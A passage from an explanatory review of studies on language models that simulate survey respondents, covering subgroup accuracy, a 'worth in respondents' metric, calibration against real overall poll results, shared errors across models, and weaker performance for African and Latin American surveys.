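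| No high school diploma | 0.823 | 0.727 |
| Graduate degree | 0.850 | 0.747 |
| Independents | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Strong Republicans | 0.836 | 0.735 |

In Kim and Lee's study, prediction improved as much for Black respondents as for white ones, although a small gap between them remained. This is good evidence that overall prediction can improve without getting worse for a minority. The gap was similar under matrix factorization, which uses no text, so Kim and Lee doubt that it arose mainly from the language model's training data. They suggest instead that opinions in some groups are less closely linked to each other.

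The AUCs probably overstate how well the system distinguished between members of a group, because Kim and Lee combined all questions before calculating the AUCs. A system using only the popularity of each opinion could score well by ranking a "yes" to a popular question above a "yes" to an unpopular one. When the researchers shuffled what the system had learned about respondents, AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still far above the chance level of 0.5. Information about individuals accounted for the difference, but much of the score did not depend on that information.

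The system also underestimated how much people within most demographic groups differ. Its advantage over prompted models largely disappeared for questions that had never been in the survey. Its accuracy on those questions was 67%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o when the prompt included ten related answers from the same person.

### Adding a real overall result

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, obtained large gains for subgroups with a much simpler addition. They asked models to estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each answer, without simulating individuals. They then converted the average error into a number of real people:

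worth in respondents = average variance of one person's answer / average squared error of the model

A model is worth 100 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 100 people. For a question that splits a population 60 to 40, a sample of that size has a typical error of about 4.9 percentage points.

The researchers used 246 questions from five weekly American polls, all published after the models' training ended. The polls reported results for 20 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, sex, ideology and party. Without any poll results, the best model for this task, Claude Fable 5.2, estimated a group's answers as accurately as a poll of 27 of its members would. Using the overall result for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members. When the prompt included the real overall result, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163. For a 60 to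 40 split, going from 27 members to 163 would reduce the typical error from about 9.4 percentage points to 3.8.

Most of this gain comes from correcting for the model's error on the whole population. A model that overestimates support for a policy overall usually overestimates it in each group too. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of everyone and 65% of young people support a policy, but a real poll finds 42% support overall. Adding the model's predicted 15-point gap to 42% gives an estimate of 57% for young people. In Bang and colleagues' tests, this correction alone raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 to 116.

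The correction works only if the predicted gaps between groups are reasonably accurate, so its success seems to conflict with the exaggerated gaps in Chen and colleagues' study. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Bang and colleagues used newer models and asked directly for percentages, while Chen and colleagues' targeting test calculated gaps from one simulated answer per person. The improvement also held up in two later polls, where using the real overall result made each of eleven models worth 3.7 to 9.8 times as much.

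However, accurate percentages don't show that a model can predict which members of a group hold which view. Bang and colleagues didn't test individual predictions, and most of their results for groups come from broad categories in one pollster's surveys. The gains may be smaller for a minority too small for a weekly poll to report separately. Good averages can also hide large errors on particular questions. On a separate collection of older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

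Comparing several models would not reliably expose such failures, because the models may agree by making the same mistakes. On the older surveys, the two strongest models' estimates were almost three times as far from the real results as from each other, measured by squared distance. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

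The models were also weakest for populations with less presence online. Without any real results, the best model was as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover Africa and Latin America, compared with 49 on new polls mainly from the United States and Western Europe. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full samples of real people for such populations, and for any single question that an important decision depends on.
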